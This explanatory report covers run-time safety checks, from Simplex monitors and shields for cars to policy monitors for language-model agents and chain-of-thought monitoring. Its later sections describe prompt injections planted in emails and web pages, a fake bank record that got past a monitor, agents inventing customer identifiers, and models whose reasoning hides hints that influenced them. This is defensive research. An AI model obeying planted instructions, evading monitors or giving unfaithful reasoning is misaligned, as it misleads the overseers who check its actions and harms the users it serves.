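Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct, and also have a much faster one that is too complicated to verify. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* shows how they can use the fast one safely. They let it rearrange the items in a list but not change, add or delete any. A small verified program then checks in one pass that the items are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that even a person could take the fast program's place.

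For a list of 1,000 items, the check takes 999 comparisons. Bubble sort, the slow program in Sha's example, may need 499,500.

A *certifying algorithm* makes this kind of check possible for harder problems by returning evidence along with its answer. For example, a program that reports that 8,051 is not prime can supply the factors 83 and 97, and the checker only has to multiply them. An auditor then verifies the checker, which is short, instead of the longer program that searches for the factors.

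A *plan validator* does the same for plans. It runs a finished plan through a model of the world, one action at a time, and confirms that every action is allowed and that the plan reaches the goal. It has to check only that plan, even though there may be billions of possible ones. Many automated cars test a planned path against formal versions of traffic rules in this way before they follow it. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes rule checkers that Rizaldi and colleagues proved correct, so that a bug in the checker can't hide a violation. It also reports that lighter checkers are more common in practice.

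A validator can show that a plan works in the model, but not that it is the best one. If the planner reports that no plan exists, the validator has no plan to check, and the planner would have to supply a proof of impossibility, which may be very long. Many decisions also have no quick test of correctness. For example, a car's computer can't establish in a few milliseconds that a steering command is the right one. Sha proposes a weaker check, which tests whether the system could still be made safe after the decision is carried out.

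### The Simplex architecture

In the *Simplex architecture*, a form of *runtime assurance*, an untrusted planner proposes each action and a monitor predicts where that action would lead. A switching rule then either releases the action or hands control to a simple backup controller. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. Sha set out the approach in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, and Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms, keeping the safety of one and gaining the features of the other.

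The monitor must check more than whether the next state is safe, because a system can be in a safe state when it is already too late to prevent a crash. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as *recoverable* if it meets all the safety limits and every later state is also recoverable when the backup controller takes over. The system releases a proposed action only if it leads to a recoverable state.

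The safety proof is by induction:

1. The system starts in a recoverable state.
2. Suppose it is in a recoverable state now. If the planner's action leads to another recoverable state, the system carries it out. Otherwise the backup controller acts, and by definition its action also leads to a recoverable state.
3. Every later state is therefore recoverable, and so within the safety limits.

The proof makes no assumptions about the planner, so the planner's proposals can be random, late or malicious. It resembles the proof of recursive feasibility in MPC, with the backup controller in place of the shifted plan.

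### A car with 38 metres of clear road

Suppose a car's backup controller brakes at 8 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 seconds. From a speed of v metres per second, the car needs

0.5v + v²/16

metres to stop. At 20 m/s this is 10 + 25 = 35 metres, and at 22 m/s it is 11 + 30.25, or about 41 metres.

The car is travelling at 20 m/s with 38 metres of clear road ahead, and its planner proposes speeding up to 22 m/s. Even if the car reached that speed instantly, it would need 41 metres to stop. The monitor rejects the plan, although nothing would have gone wrong in the next second.

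Suppose the planner proposes to hold the speed at 20 m/s, and the monitor checks ten times a second. The car covers 2 metres between checks. After the first step it would have 36 metres left and need 35 to stop, so the monitor allows the step. After the second it would have only 34 metres left, so the monitor blocks that step, and the backup controller starts to brake with 36 metres left. The car stops one metre short of the obstacle.

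If the monitor had checked only the car's present state, it would have found 36 metres of road and allowed the second step, and the car would have hit the obstacle. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a common alternative, which is to check the present state with a margin for how far the system can move in one step.

### What engineers still have to verify

Sha lists three properties. Faults in the planner must not be able to corrupt the monitor or the backup controller, these two must run on time, and they must work correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed. Verifying these properties is much less work than verifying the planner, but an error in any of them invalidates the proof.

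Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can stabilise it.

The F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system applies the same idea to a human pilot. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the pilot is about to leave too little room for this recovery manoeuvre, the system flies it.

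*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes two approaches to the backup controller. In the first, engineers put most of the verification effort into the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic. In the second, the system checks each backup plan at run time and can always return to the last one that passed, so engineers don't have to assume anything about the backup controller. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that the second approach is safe. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. Engineers can therefore use a backup controller that works well but is too complicated to verify in advance.

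### Shields computed from a rule

Mazzi and colleagues' shield for POMCP used rules fitted to recorded decisions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) instead compute a shield from a safety rule and a rough model of the surroundings. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold now, next or always. The model must allow for everything the real surroundings might do, but can omit anything irrelevant to the rule.

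A program then combines the rule and the model into a game. At each turn the surroundings change in any way the model permits, and the agent then takes an action. The program finds all the states from which the agent can keep following the rule forever, whatever the surroundings do. At run time the shield allows only actions that lead to these states.

For example, an agent may control the valve that fills a 100-litre water tank, which must never overflow or run dry. The open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. If the agent opens the valve when the tank holds 93 litres, the level may reach 99 litres before the agent can close the valve again. If it opens the valve at 94 litres, the tank could fill completely. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres,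 although the rule does not state that limit. The game for this tank has 602 states.

A shield can remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Replacing the choice also works for an agent that has already been trained without a shield. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if the environment could then force a safety violation by behaving in a way the model permits.

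In one set of experiments, shields were tested on agents that were learning by trial and error. A simulated car that learned to drive around a block never crashed with its shield, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield prevented every violation of two rules about when to surface, and the agent scored about as well as it did without the shield. Computing each shield for the car and for two grid worlds took two seconds or less. These models were small, though, and the game that must be solved to compute a shield grows with the size of both the model and the rule.

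Some of the shielded agents learned faster than the unshielded ones, because they could learn from an unsafe choice without suffering its consequences. But a shielded agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions by itself, so the shield has to stay on after training.

### Predictive safety filters

A shield of this kind is an explicit policy for what the agent may do, computed for every state of the model beforehand. For systems with continuous positions and speeds, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, do the calculation at run time, and only for the current state. Their *predictive safety filter* uses MPC to look for a backup plan. If the planner proposes the input p, the filter chooses inputs u(0), u(1), …, u(N−1) to minimise

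‖p − u(0)‖

while the predicted states and inputs stay within their limits and the last state lies in a set that is known to be safe. The filter then applies u(0). If the planner's input is safe, u(0) equals p and the filter changes nothing. Otherwise it makes the smallest change that leaves a way back to safety. In the car example, a simple Simplex system would react to the refused plan by braking, whereas a filter could allow a gentler acceleration.

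If the filter can't find a new backup plan, it follows the rest of the previous one. When that plan ends, the system is in the safe set, where a simple controller can keep it.

Wabersich and Zeilinger also allow for errors in a model learned from data. They tighten the limits towards the end of the plan, much as in tube MPC. They prove that, if the model's error is small enough, the system stays within its limits at all times with a chosen probability.

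In a simulation, a learning program had to swing a pendulum from hanging down to upright, at 180 degrees, without going past 185 degrees. The filter planned 20 steps ahead, and each backup plan had to end with the pendulum moving slowly near its hanging position. With Wabersich and Zeilinger's settings, the limits shrink by 2% at the first planned step and by about 38% at the last. The program succeeded after eight attempts, or 30 seconds of motion, without breaking a limit. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. The same program broke the limits when it ran without the filter.

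### Fail-safe plans for automated cars

A self-driving car can't predict exactly how other road users will move. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff therefore compute every place that other road users could legally reach in the next few seconds. Their system then finds the last point on the car's intended path from which it could still brake or swerve clear of all these places. From that point, the system plans a *fail-safe trajectory* that ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable area.

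The car may follow a new path only if the system has found a fail-safe trajectory for it. Otherwise it keeps following the last verified path, including the fail-safe part at its end. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe, so the induction proof applies.

Behind another vehicle, the distance the car needs depends on how hard that vehicle could brake. If the car travels at v and brakes at a, with a delay d, and the vehicle ahead travels at w and can brake at b, where b is at least a, the safe distance is

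v²/(2a) − w²/(2b) + v·d

The car in the earlier example needs a gap of only 10 metres behind a vehicle that also travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s². If the vehicle ahead could brake at 10 m/s², the gap would have to be 15 metres. Swerving can sometimes begin later than braking, but the next lane must be free. With the same half-second delay and a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s², the car needs about 29 metres to move 3.5 metres sideways before it reaches a stationary obstacle, compared with 35 metres to stop.

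Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series. In one, they gave the car a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds, weaved from side to side and ignored a foam car in its lane. The safety system took over after seven seconds and stopped the BMW directly in front of the foam car. In another, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In three experiments they describe in detail, verification took between 13 and 26 milliseconds.

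To find out how often the system would intervene in ordinary traffic, they recorded four drives by a human along a 17-kilometre route near Munich and ran the checks afterwards. In the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed, or 1.64%. Pek and Althoff's percentages imply these counts:

| Reason for the failed check | Number | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | yes |
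| The car's picture of its surroundings was too uncertain | 18 | yes |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | yes |
| The system lacked the right-of-way rules | 33 | no |
| The solver failed to find a plan | 14 | no |
| A vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | no |

The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. Better maps, rules and solvers could prevent many such interventions. The test used a human driver's choices, so an automated planner might trigger the system more or less often.

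*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) calls the resulting guarantee *legal safety*. The car never causes an accident as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules, but a driver who breaks them may still hit it. This limitation is deliberate. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) points out that a system that assumed every nearby driver was trying to hit the car would predict a collision every few seconds in dense traffic.

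*SanDRA* (2025) applies similar checks to driving decisions proposed by a language model. It also computes fail-safe plans in parallel, so the car does not have to rely on the language model for a safe fallback.

### Backups that also make progress

A backup controller that stops the agent can keep it safe but also prevent it from doing its job. *Model predictive shielding* simulates the backup controller from the state that a proposed action would lead to, and rejects the action if the backup couldn't bring the agent to a safe resting state from there. The backup then typically halts the agent, even when there is a safe way around an obstacle.

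*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) adds a second planner. When the shield rejects an action, this planner uses MCTS to look for a short sequence of actions that makes progress towards the goal and passes only through recoverable states. If it finds none, the ordinary backup takes over. The search uses only 100 expansions, far too few for the convergence theorems to be useful. A poor search can slow the agent down but can't make it unsafe, because every action still has to pass the check.

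Across 13 simulated tasks, the new shield intervened 76% less often than ordinary model predictive shielding, and the trained agents earned 29% higher returns. The gains were especially large in a task where the agent had to pass through openings in two thick, rotating walls. For an agent that could accelerate in any direction, interventions fell from about 240 to 24 per attempt, and the average return rose from −0.9 to 13.0. The ordinary shield's backup kept pushing the agent away from the first opening, so the agent had little chance to learn how to get through.

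The proof requires a model that predicts the result of every action exactly. The planner also took 0.4 seconds per step when the shield intervened, and a car at 20 m/s would travel 8 metres in that time. Banerjee and colleagues used unoptimised code on a single processor thread, so a faster version should be possible.

### Wrong models and missing information

All these systems check predictions, and a wrong prediction can pass the check. If ice reduces the car's braking from 8 to 3 m/s², the car needs about 77 metres to stop from 20 m/s. With 38 metres clear, the monitor would still classify the car as safe, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 15 m/s. A similar mistake could make the water tank overflow. If the inflow were 3 litres a second instead of at most 2, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres before the agent was allowed to close it.

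Damage can make an accurate model wrong. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure may change how a system moves so much that the original monitor and backup controller no longer work. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) note in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even minor deviations from the model can leave a predictive safety filter without a solution. They add a second planning problem that always has a solution because it lets the system exceed its limits, with a penalty for doing so. Solving it steers the system back to where the original filter works, but the system may already have broken a limit by then.

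The monitor also needs to know what obstacles are around the car. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects an obstacle as soon as it enters the sensors' field of view. At a blind corner, the car has to allow for an obstacle just out of sight, so it must be able to stop within the distance it can see. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) finds that the car must drive more cautiously if its fail-safe plan is more comfortable. For example, a car that can see 38 metres ahead may drive at about 21 m/s if its fail-safe plan brakes at 8 m/s², but only at about 15.5 m/s if the plan brakes at 4 m/s².

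Even a monitor with perfect information has to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the operating system crashes and stops the monitor or the backup controller, the guarantee no longer holds. Sha's group proposed building the backup into a separate chip that doesn't depend on the operating system.

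### When there is no safe alternative

The induction proof requires that the system start in a recoverable state and that the backup be able to keep it safe forever. A car can stop, but stopping in a tunnel or on a railway crossing may be dangerous, so Pek and Althoff restrict where a fail-safe trajectory may end. An aircraft in flight needs an escape route it can fly and enough fuel to reach a runway afterwards.

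Engineers also have to show which states are recoverable, but can often prove this for only some of them. The monitor must then treat the rest as unsafe, so it takes control earlier than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that fast checks based on precomputed certificates become more conservative when those certificates are restrictive. It describes designs that reduce this problem by combining several backup controllers. Engineers have more to verify with each controller they add.

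### Harm that the rule doesn't mention

A monitor enforces only the rule it was given. The two rules in Seaquest kept the submarine from running out of oxygen and from surfacing needlessly, but did not stop it from colliding with an enemy. A car with a perfect collision check can still take its passenger to the wrong town or block an ambulance.

Designers can add a rule if they can state it precisely and the system can measure what the rule refers to. This works well for distances, speeds and water levels. It is much harder to write a formula that detects whether an agent has given misleading advice or misunderstood what its user wanted. Even if a monitor could recognise such a mistake, it would need a safe action to substitute, and refusing to act may itself do harm.

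## How well do run-time checks work on language-model agents?

Run-time checks can stop a language-model agent from breaking a precise rule about its recorded actions. They are much less reliable when the wording of a message causes the harm, or when an attacker can tamper with the records. Blocking an unsafe action also doesn't ensure that the agent will finish its task safely.

The checks on cars and aircraft relied on a measured state, a numerical rule and a backup manoeuvre. A language-model agent acts through messages, code and *tool calls*, which are requests such as "send $800 to this account" that the scaffold carries out. A monitor can check the calls and their results, but not whether an invoice is genuine. The rules are usually company policies in ordinary language. There may also be no safe fallback. If an agent has cancelled a customer's flight and a check then blocks the new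 booking, the customer has no flight.

### Checking a payment

Suppose a company forbids its agent to pay more than $500 without an approval from the past 24 hours. An engineer can write this as

□ ∀p, a: (pay(p, a) ∧ a > 500) → ◆[0, 24 h] approved(p, a)

At every moment (□), for every payee p and amount a, if the agent requests a payment above $500, then somebody must have approved that amount for that payee at some point in the previous 24 hours (◆). The scaffold holds each payment until the monitor has compared it with the log:

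| Time | Recorded event | Verdict | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The manager approves $800 for Acme | | |
| Monday 09:05 | The agent requests $800 for Acme | allowed: the approval is 5 minutes old | the scaffold pays |
| Monday 09:10 | The agent requests $800 for Birch | violation: no approval for Birch | the scaffold blocks the payment and asks the manager |
| Monday 09:20 | The manager approves $800 for Birch | | |
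| Monday 09:21 | The agent requests $800 for Birch | allowed: the approval is 1 minute old | the scaffold pays |
| Wednesday 10:00 | The agent requests $800 for Acme | violation: the approval is 49 hours old | the scaffold blocks the payment and asks the manager |

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) works out what such a check needs. The log must distinguish blocked attempts from completed payments. Otherwise the monitor could go into a permanent state of violation after the blocked attempt at 09:10 and also reject the properly approved request at 09:21. The approval has to come from the manager through a trusted channel, because the agent's own claim that somebody approved a payment isn't evidence. The log must also contain every fact the rule depends on. If it recorded approvals without the payee's name, no monitor that read only this log could tell an approval for Acme from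 one for Birch.

Ferrando proves that blocking prevents every violation under four conditions:

- Every action that has an effect passes through the check.
- Checks and actions happen one at a time, so each check sees what the agent has really done so far.
- The check rejects every action that would break the rule.
- The scaffold blocks the action if the check rejects it or fails to answer.

The proof is an induction like the one for the Simplex architecture, but ordinary software can easily violate its conditions. An agent that writes and runs its own code may reach the bank's website without using the payment tool. If the rule limited total spending to $500 a day, two simultaneous requests for $400 could both pass, because each check would run before the other payment was recorded.

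### Rules for single actions

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for rules of this kind. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. For example, before any transfer, if the recipient isn't a family member, the scaffold asks the user to confirm. Other possible responses are stopping the agent, making the model reconsider, and carrying out a preset action. Engineers write each condition as a short program. For a household robot, one condition checks whether an object is on a list of things that are allowed to get wet, so the robot can pour water on a houseplant but not on a laptop.

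Wang and colleagues tested the rules on 750 requests for risky code. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In 58 of the unflagged cases, the program lacked the requested fault. The rules flagged 91% of the cases that remain when those 58 are excluded. The researchers read the flagged programs and found that about one in six was harmless.

Without the rules, a simulated household robot completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category; with them, it completed none in any of the ten categories. Its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. A self-driving system obeyed the law in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken it.

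These results are favourable partly because the researchers wrote the rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87% of the risky code and 71% of the household hazards, and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios.

### Predicting a violation

A rule about a single action may trigger too late to help. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the chance that the agent will stay safe from its present state onwards. It simplifies the state to a few yes-or-no facts, then counts how often the agent moves from each simplified state to each other one in recorded runs. These counts give a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one. The monitor intervenes when the chance of staying safe falls below a threshold.

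For example, suppose a robot has turned on a stove. From the kitchen, it turns the stove off with probability 0.9 and walks out with probability 0.1. From outside, it returns with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays away until the pan burns. If k and o are the chances of a safe ending from the kitchen and from outside, then

k = 0.9 + 0.1·o and o = 0.6·k

which gives k ≈ 0.96 and o ≈ 0.57. With a threshold of 0.8, the monitor would call the robot back as soon as it left the kitchen.

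In driving tests, the monitor warned of a violation up to 15.8 seconds ahead at a threshold that raised no false alarms, and up to 38.7 seconds ahead at stricter thresholds. With household agents, prompting the model to think again cut unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agents kept 80% of their original task completion rate. Stopping the agent cut unsafe behaviour by 94%, but agents completed fewer tasks than with prompting.

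The accuracy of the predictions depends on the recordings and the chosen facts. If a developer updates the model, the old probabilities may no longer apply. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested only driving and household agents, where an expert can list what matters, such as whether the stove is on. Such a list would be harder to write for an agent that answers a company's email.

### Proving the plan before using a tool

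*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write its whole plan as a small program, which a verifier must prove follows the rules before the agent can use any tool. In one example, a plan looks up an airline booking, cancels it if the customer made it within 24 hours, and otherwise refuses. The plan omits the airline's required check that the customer hasn't already flown any part of the trip, so the verifier rejects it and sends the error back to the model for repair.

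The verifier checks that every tool will receive permitted inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through the plan follows the policy. It can also require a later step, such as reading a file back after writing to it, which a monitor that only approves or blocks the next call can't do.

The proof relies on a *contract* for each tool, which states what inputs the tool needs and what it guarantees. If a tool violates its contract, the proof no longer holds. The agent may depart from its plan, and the verifier may fail to prove every rule. Because of these gaps, a monitor also checks each tool call. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can consult the remaining steps of the plan.

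He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models. For Claude Opus 4.6, the table gives the percentage of tasks completed without breaking a rule, with the percentage completed in any way in brackets:

| Tasks | No checks | AgentSpec | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings (50) | 52.0 (64.0) | 56.0 (62.0) | 88.0 (88.0) |
| Online shop (114) | 46.5 (53.5) | 37.7 (44.7) | 90.4 (90.4) |
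| Files and terminal (43) | 11.6 (30.2) | 9.3 (27.9) | 18.6 (18.6) |

No model broke a rule in any task under Soteria. With AgentSpec, models kept to the rules in 46.5% to 93% of tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark. Soteria's perfect score follows largely from its design, because the researchers counted violations with the same formulas the monitor enforced. They also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. Opus completed fewer file tasks overall with Soteria than with no checks.

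A verified plan alone didn't keep the agents within the rules. Without the monitor, GPT-5.4 mini followed the rules in 80% of the airline tasks and Gemini 3 Flash in 58%. Adding the monitor raised both to 100%, and neither model completed fewer tasks. This comparison doesn't show how well the monitor would work without a plan, because He and colleagues added it last.

Planning also raised the cost of an airline task with Opus from $0.32 to about $0.80, because the agent made a new plan at each turn of the conversation. On the file tasks, where the agent needed only one plan, Soteria cost less than running Opus without checks.

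### General rules on recorded attacks

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied five rules, not designed for any particular application, to existing recordings of agents from two benchmarks. AgentDojo plants malicious instructions in the emails and documents that an agent reads. STAC consists of 483 attacks assembled from tool calls that look harmless individually. The rules had the same form as the payment rule, but without the time limit. They required approval before the agent deleted something, disabled a protection, paid, sent data out or changed a setting.

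| Recordings | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |

At these rates, most alerts would be false wherever attacks are rare. If one run in a hundred contained a successful attack, about 2% of flagged runs would contain one. In 52% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, however, a rule fired before the final harmful call, early enough for the warning to be useful.

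Most of the false alarms occur because an AgentDojo run contains only one user message, so the user never gets a chance to approve anything. The rule "no payment without approval" therefore flags every payment. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97% of successful attacks and 79% of harmless runs. Approvals are common where agents talk to customers. In 52.5% of 1,980 recordings from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, the customer gives permission before the agent changes anything.

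A more specific rule can distinguish between runs that make the same sequence of calls. In two of the banking runs, the agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. The money goes to a known supplier in one run and to an account number that appears only in a malicious email in the other. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that flags a payment only if the receiving account is missing from earlier records. For GPT-4o, the rule reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless banking runs, but also lowered detection from 79% to 70%.

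However, an attacker could defeat this rule by planting one line that looked like a bank record. This worked in 94% of the runs the rule would otherwise have flagged. The researchers then changed the rule to trust an account number only if it came in reply to a lookup the agent had made. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and the rule still caught as many of the original attacks. An attacker who controlled the lookup tool could still defeat the new rule.

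These rules check what the agent does, so they miss most harm in what it writes. On R-Judge, a third set of recordings that includes privacy leaks and dangerous advice, they flagged 24% of unsafe cases and 16% of safe ones. Kekatos and colleagues never reran an agent, so their results can't show what it would have done after being blocked.

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, combines rules about actions with checks on text. In one scenario, an agent gets a protected medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, and amends the cargo list. The cargo field is still set to "cargo", but the free text mentions ammunition. The monitor has to combine the aircraft's position, the earlier marking and the meaning of the text to refuse the crossing.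 In simulation, the combined checks stopped every attack without a false alarm, and four in five of the missions they interrupted still reached a permitted outcome.

### Turning ordinary language into formulas

The payment formula may not match what the company meant. The agent could pay Acme $800 twice in one day on a single approval, or avoid the limit with two payments of $450. An engineer has to notice these gaps and find out which payments the company wanted to prevent.

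*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and identifies translating written rules into formal language as the main bottleneck. It cites a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated written planning problems into a formal planning language. The output was grammatically valid in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2%. A verifier that relied on a mistranslated rule could prove that an agent obeys a rule nobody intended. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and formalising a planning problem is a different task from formalising a company policy, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current models can formalise a policy.

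He et al. had a model draft the formulas, then checked them by hand against each clause of the policy. This took a few hours and produced 24 to 41 formulas per benchmark. That is practical for a policy on cancelling flights, where the rules refer to particular tool calls.

The survey also found that run-time monitors guarantee only the next action or a short sequence, while existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. Long software tasks can take hundreds of actions. A monitor may therefore approve every step and still let the agent reach a point where it can't finish the task without breaking a rule. Soteria, which appeared after the survey's main search in May 2026, can rule this out for the plans it verifies in full.

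Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for seven of their nine main claims as "very low", usually because only one or two narrow studies support the claim. Their survey of 38 studies is also incomplete. When they repeated their search in September, they found ten more eligible studies that had been available before the first search.

### Blocking actions and completing tasks safely

In *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a verifier blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the models still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. The study ran two small open models on 50 airline and 115 shop tasks from τ-bench, with and without the verifier. The verifier was the same model with different instructions. It could reject an action up to three times, after which the scaffold carried out the last proposal anyway.

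The table compares agents without a verifier to agents whose verifier had the company's policy in its instructions:

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
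| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The table shows that safe completion was close to zero without the verifier and, if anything, slightly higher with it. It therefore doesn't support Dantas and colleagues, who list this study as evidence that enforcement reduces safe completion. The verifier's clear drawback was that agents with it used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

The 94% figure applies to only one model, GPT-OSS-20B, on the shop tasks. It is also a rate per action, and a task may contain many actions. If an agent proposed ten unsafe actions and the verifier had an independent 94% chance of catching each one, it would catch all ten 54% of the time.

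Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with the other results. Almost every shop task that GPT-OSS-20B completed still contained a violation, although the scaffold had to let a rejected action through in only 28 episodes in the whole study. The verifier must therefore have approved many actions that the researchers' separate audit counted as violations.

In most of these violations, the agent invented identifiers. In one case with no verifier, a simulated customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this, and the agent completed the task without establishing who the customer was. A verifier that reads only the proposed call may not notice that the name is made up. Sah and colleagues propose an ordinary program that checks whether each identifier appeared earlier in the records.

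A rejection by itself made little difference to whether an agent completed its task. Agents completed 21.3% of tasks with no rejections or tool errors, and 18.7% of tasks with only rejections. These figures include unsafe completions, but they suggest that the models were poor at the tasks. Soteria's much better results on a newer version of the benchmark came from stronger models with a plan to follow. The two studies define violations differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

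Run-time checks can also help by guiding the agent's next step. *SKILLSENTRY* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) monitored agents that followed written procedures, advised them at each step, and made them continue if they tried to finish before completing every required step. Task success rose by 24.1% on average across 15 procedures. The study measured reliability, and nobody has shown that the same guidance reduces unsafe actions.

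## Can the written reasoning serve as evidence about the decision?

A language model's written reasoning is useful evidence about its decisions, but it doesn't prove why the model acted. Monitors that can read the reasoning catch more misbehaviour than monitors that see only actions. However, the reasoning sometimes omits something that influenced the decision, and OpenAI found that the reasoning of one of its newest models reveals less than its predecessor's did.

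A lookup table gives an investigator only a situation and the action listed for it. An agent that deliberates at run time can also leave a record of how it reached the action. What this record proves depends on how the program derives the action from it.

### Plans, search trees and text

An MPC controller can log its plan. If the cart at 2.5 logs the plan −1, −1, −0.5, an auditor can confirm, without trusting the solver, that every move is within the motor's limit, that the plan ends at the charger, and that the cart carried out the first move. The later moves are weaker evidence of what the cart will do, because the controller replans before each one, and a push can make even a valid plan fail.

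A tree search can log the moves it tried, the number of visits to each and their average results. If one move had 90 visits and the other had 10, and the program always plays the most visited move, the auditor knows exactly why it played the first one. But the log doesn't show whether the averages were right, or how good an untried move would have been. KataGo's win estimates, for example, were far too high in many games it lost.

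No fixed rule connects a reasoning model's text to its action. If the model writes "I chose Acme because it is cheapest", an auditor can look up the prices but can't tell from the sentence whether price determined the choice.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

Researchers call the reasoning text a *chain of thought*. It is *faithful* if it reflects the causes of the answer, and *monitorable* if a reader can predict the behaviour of concern from it.

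Suppose an agent is choosing between two suppliers, and a line planted in a web page makes it choose one called Birch. The agent writes, "Birch delivers fastest, so I'll pay it now and ask for approval afterwards." The text is unfaithful because it gives the wrong reason for the choice. But a monitor that checks the text for unapproved payments can still stop this one. The text is therefore monitorable for unapproved payments, though not for the influence of planted instructions. A text can also be faithful without being monitorable if, for instance, it records the true causes in a shorthand that no reader can follow.

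Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which reasoning can be unfaithful, with a test for each:

- **The model settles on an answer first and then writes a justification.** Testers add something to the prompt that changes the answer, and check whether the text mentions it.
- **The model needs the extra computation that comes with writing, but the words don't match that computation.** Testers alter or delete parts of the text and see whether the answers get worse.
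- **The exact choice of words carries information that an ordinary reader would miss.** Testers reword the text without changing its apparent meaning and see whether performance drops.

No single test detects all three.

### Hints that models use but don't mention

In the usual version of the first test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as "I think the answer is A". If the hint makes the model switch to A, they check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint. Chen and others found in 2025 that reasoning models often don't acknowledge it.

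*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models:

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both the reasoning and the answer | 32.3% |
| Only the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only the answer | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have learned about the hint in a third of these cases, compared with 88% for someone who also read the reasoning.

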